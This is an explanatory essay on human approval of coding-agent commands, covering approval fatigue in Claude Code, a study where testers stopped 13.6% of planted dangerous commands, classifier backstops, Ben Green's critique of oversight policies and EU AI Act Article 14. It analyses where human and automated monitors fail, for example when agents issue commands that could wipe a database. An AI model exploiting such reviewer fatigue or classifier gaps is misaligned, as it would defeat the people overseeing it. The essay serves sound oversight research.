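Coding agents, which write software and run commands, provide a large-scale test of asking humans for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

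A controlled study supports that description. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue and the rarity of dangerous commands could both explain the drop. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

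The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, or about 5%. If human and classifier errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Their average catch rate therefore overstates how much they would catch as a backup to the classifier. Anthropic's system nonetheless returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and by then the user may have been working for hours.

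Anthropic published these figures to support a product change, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so real users may do better. Users seem to scrutinise some requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though they may simply prefer another plan. An AI that asks less often, about larger decisions, might get more careful answers.

### Is a weak overseer better than none?

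Human review can still be worthwhile when the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer also wrongly stops 3% of the harmless ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous command is more than about 22 times the benefit of a harmless one. A command that wipes a company's database easily meets that condition.

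This calculation assumes that adding a reviewer changes nothing else. Ben Green disputes that in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security. Agencies then adopt faulty algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and the reviewer can take the blame for errors.

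The reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands offsets an increase of about 16% in their number. Suppose 1 in every 100 of an agent's commands is dangerous and a company without a reviewer lets them all through. If having the reviewer makes the company feel safe using an agent that issues twice as many dangerous commands, 1.7 in every 100 will be dangerous and get through. The two positions therefore differ largely over how organisations behave once they have an overseer, which none of the off-switch models includes. Green's doubts about overseers' ability also don't apply equally everywhere. The call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, with the help of records and phone calls that the model didn't use.

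European law also relies on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law.

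Awareness is a modest requirement, given how little warnings have helped in experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that a planned form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. An organisation could collect some of that evidence by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests among the real ones. With 100 planted requests, it could measure a catch rate near 14% to within about 7 percentage points, and with 500 to within about 3. The planted requests would have to be rare, because reviewers who see dangerous requests more often than usual may start to check more carefully.
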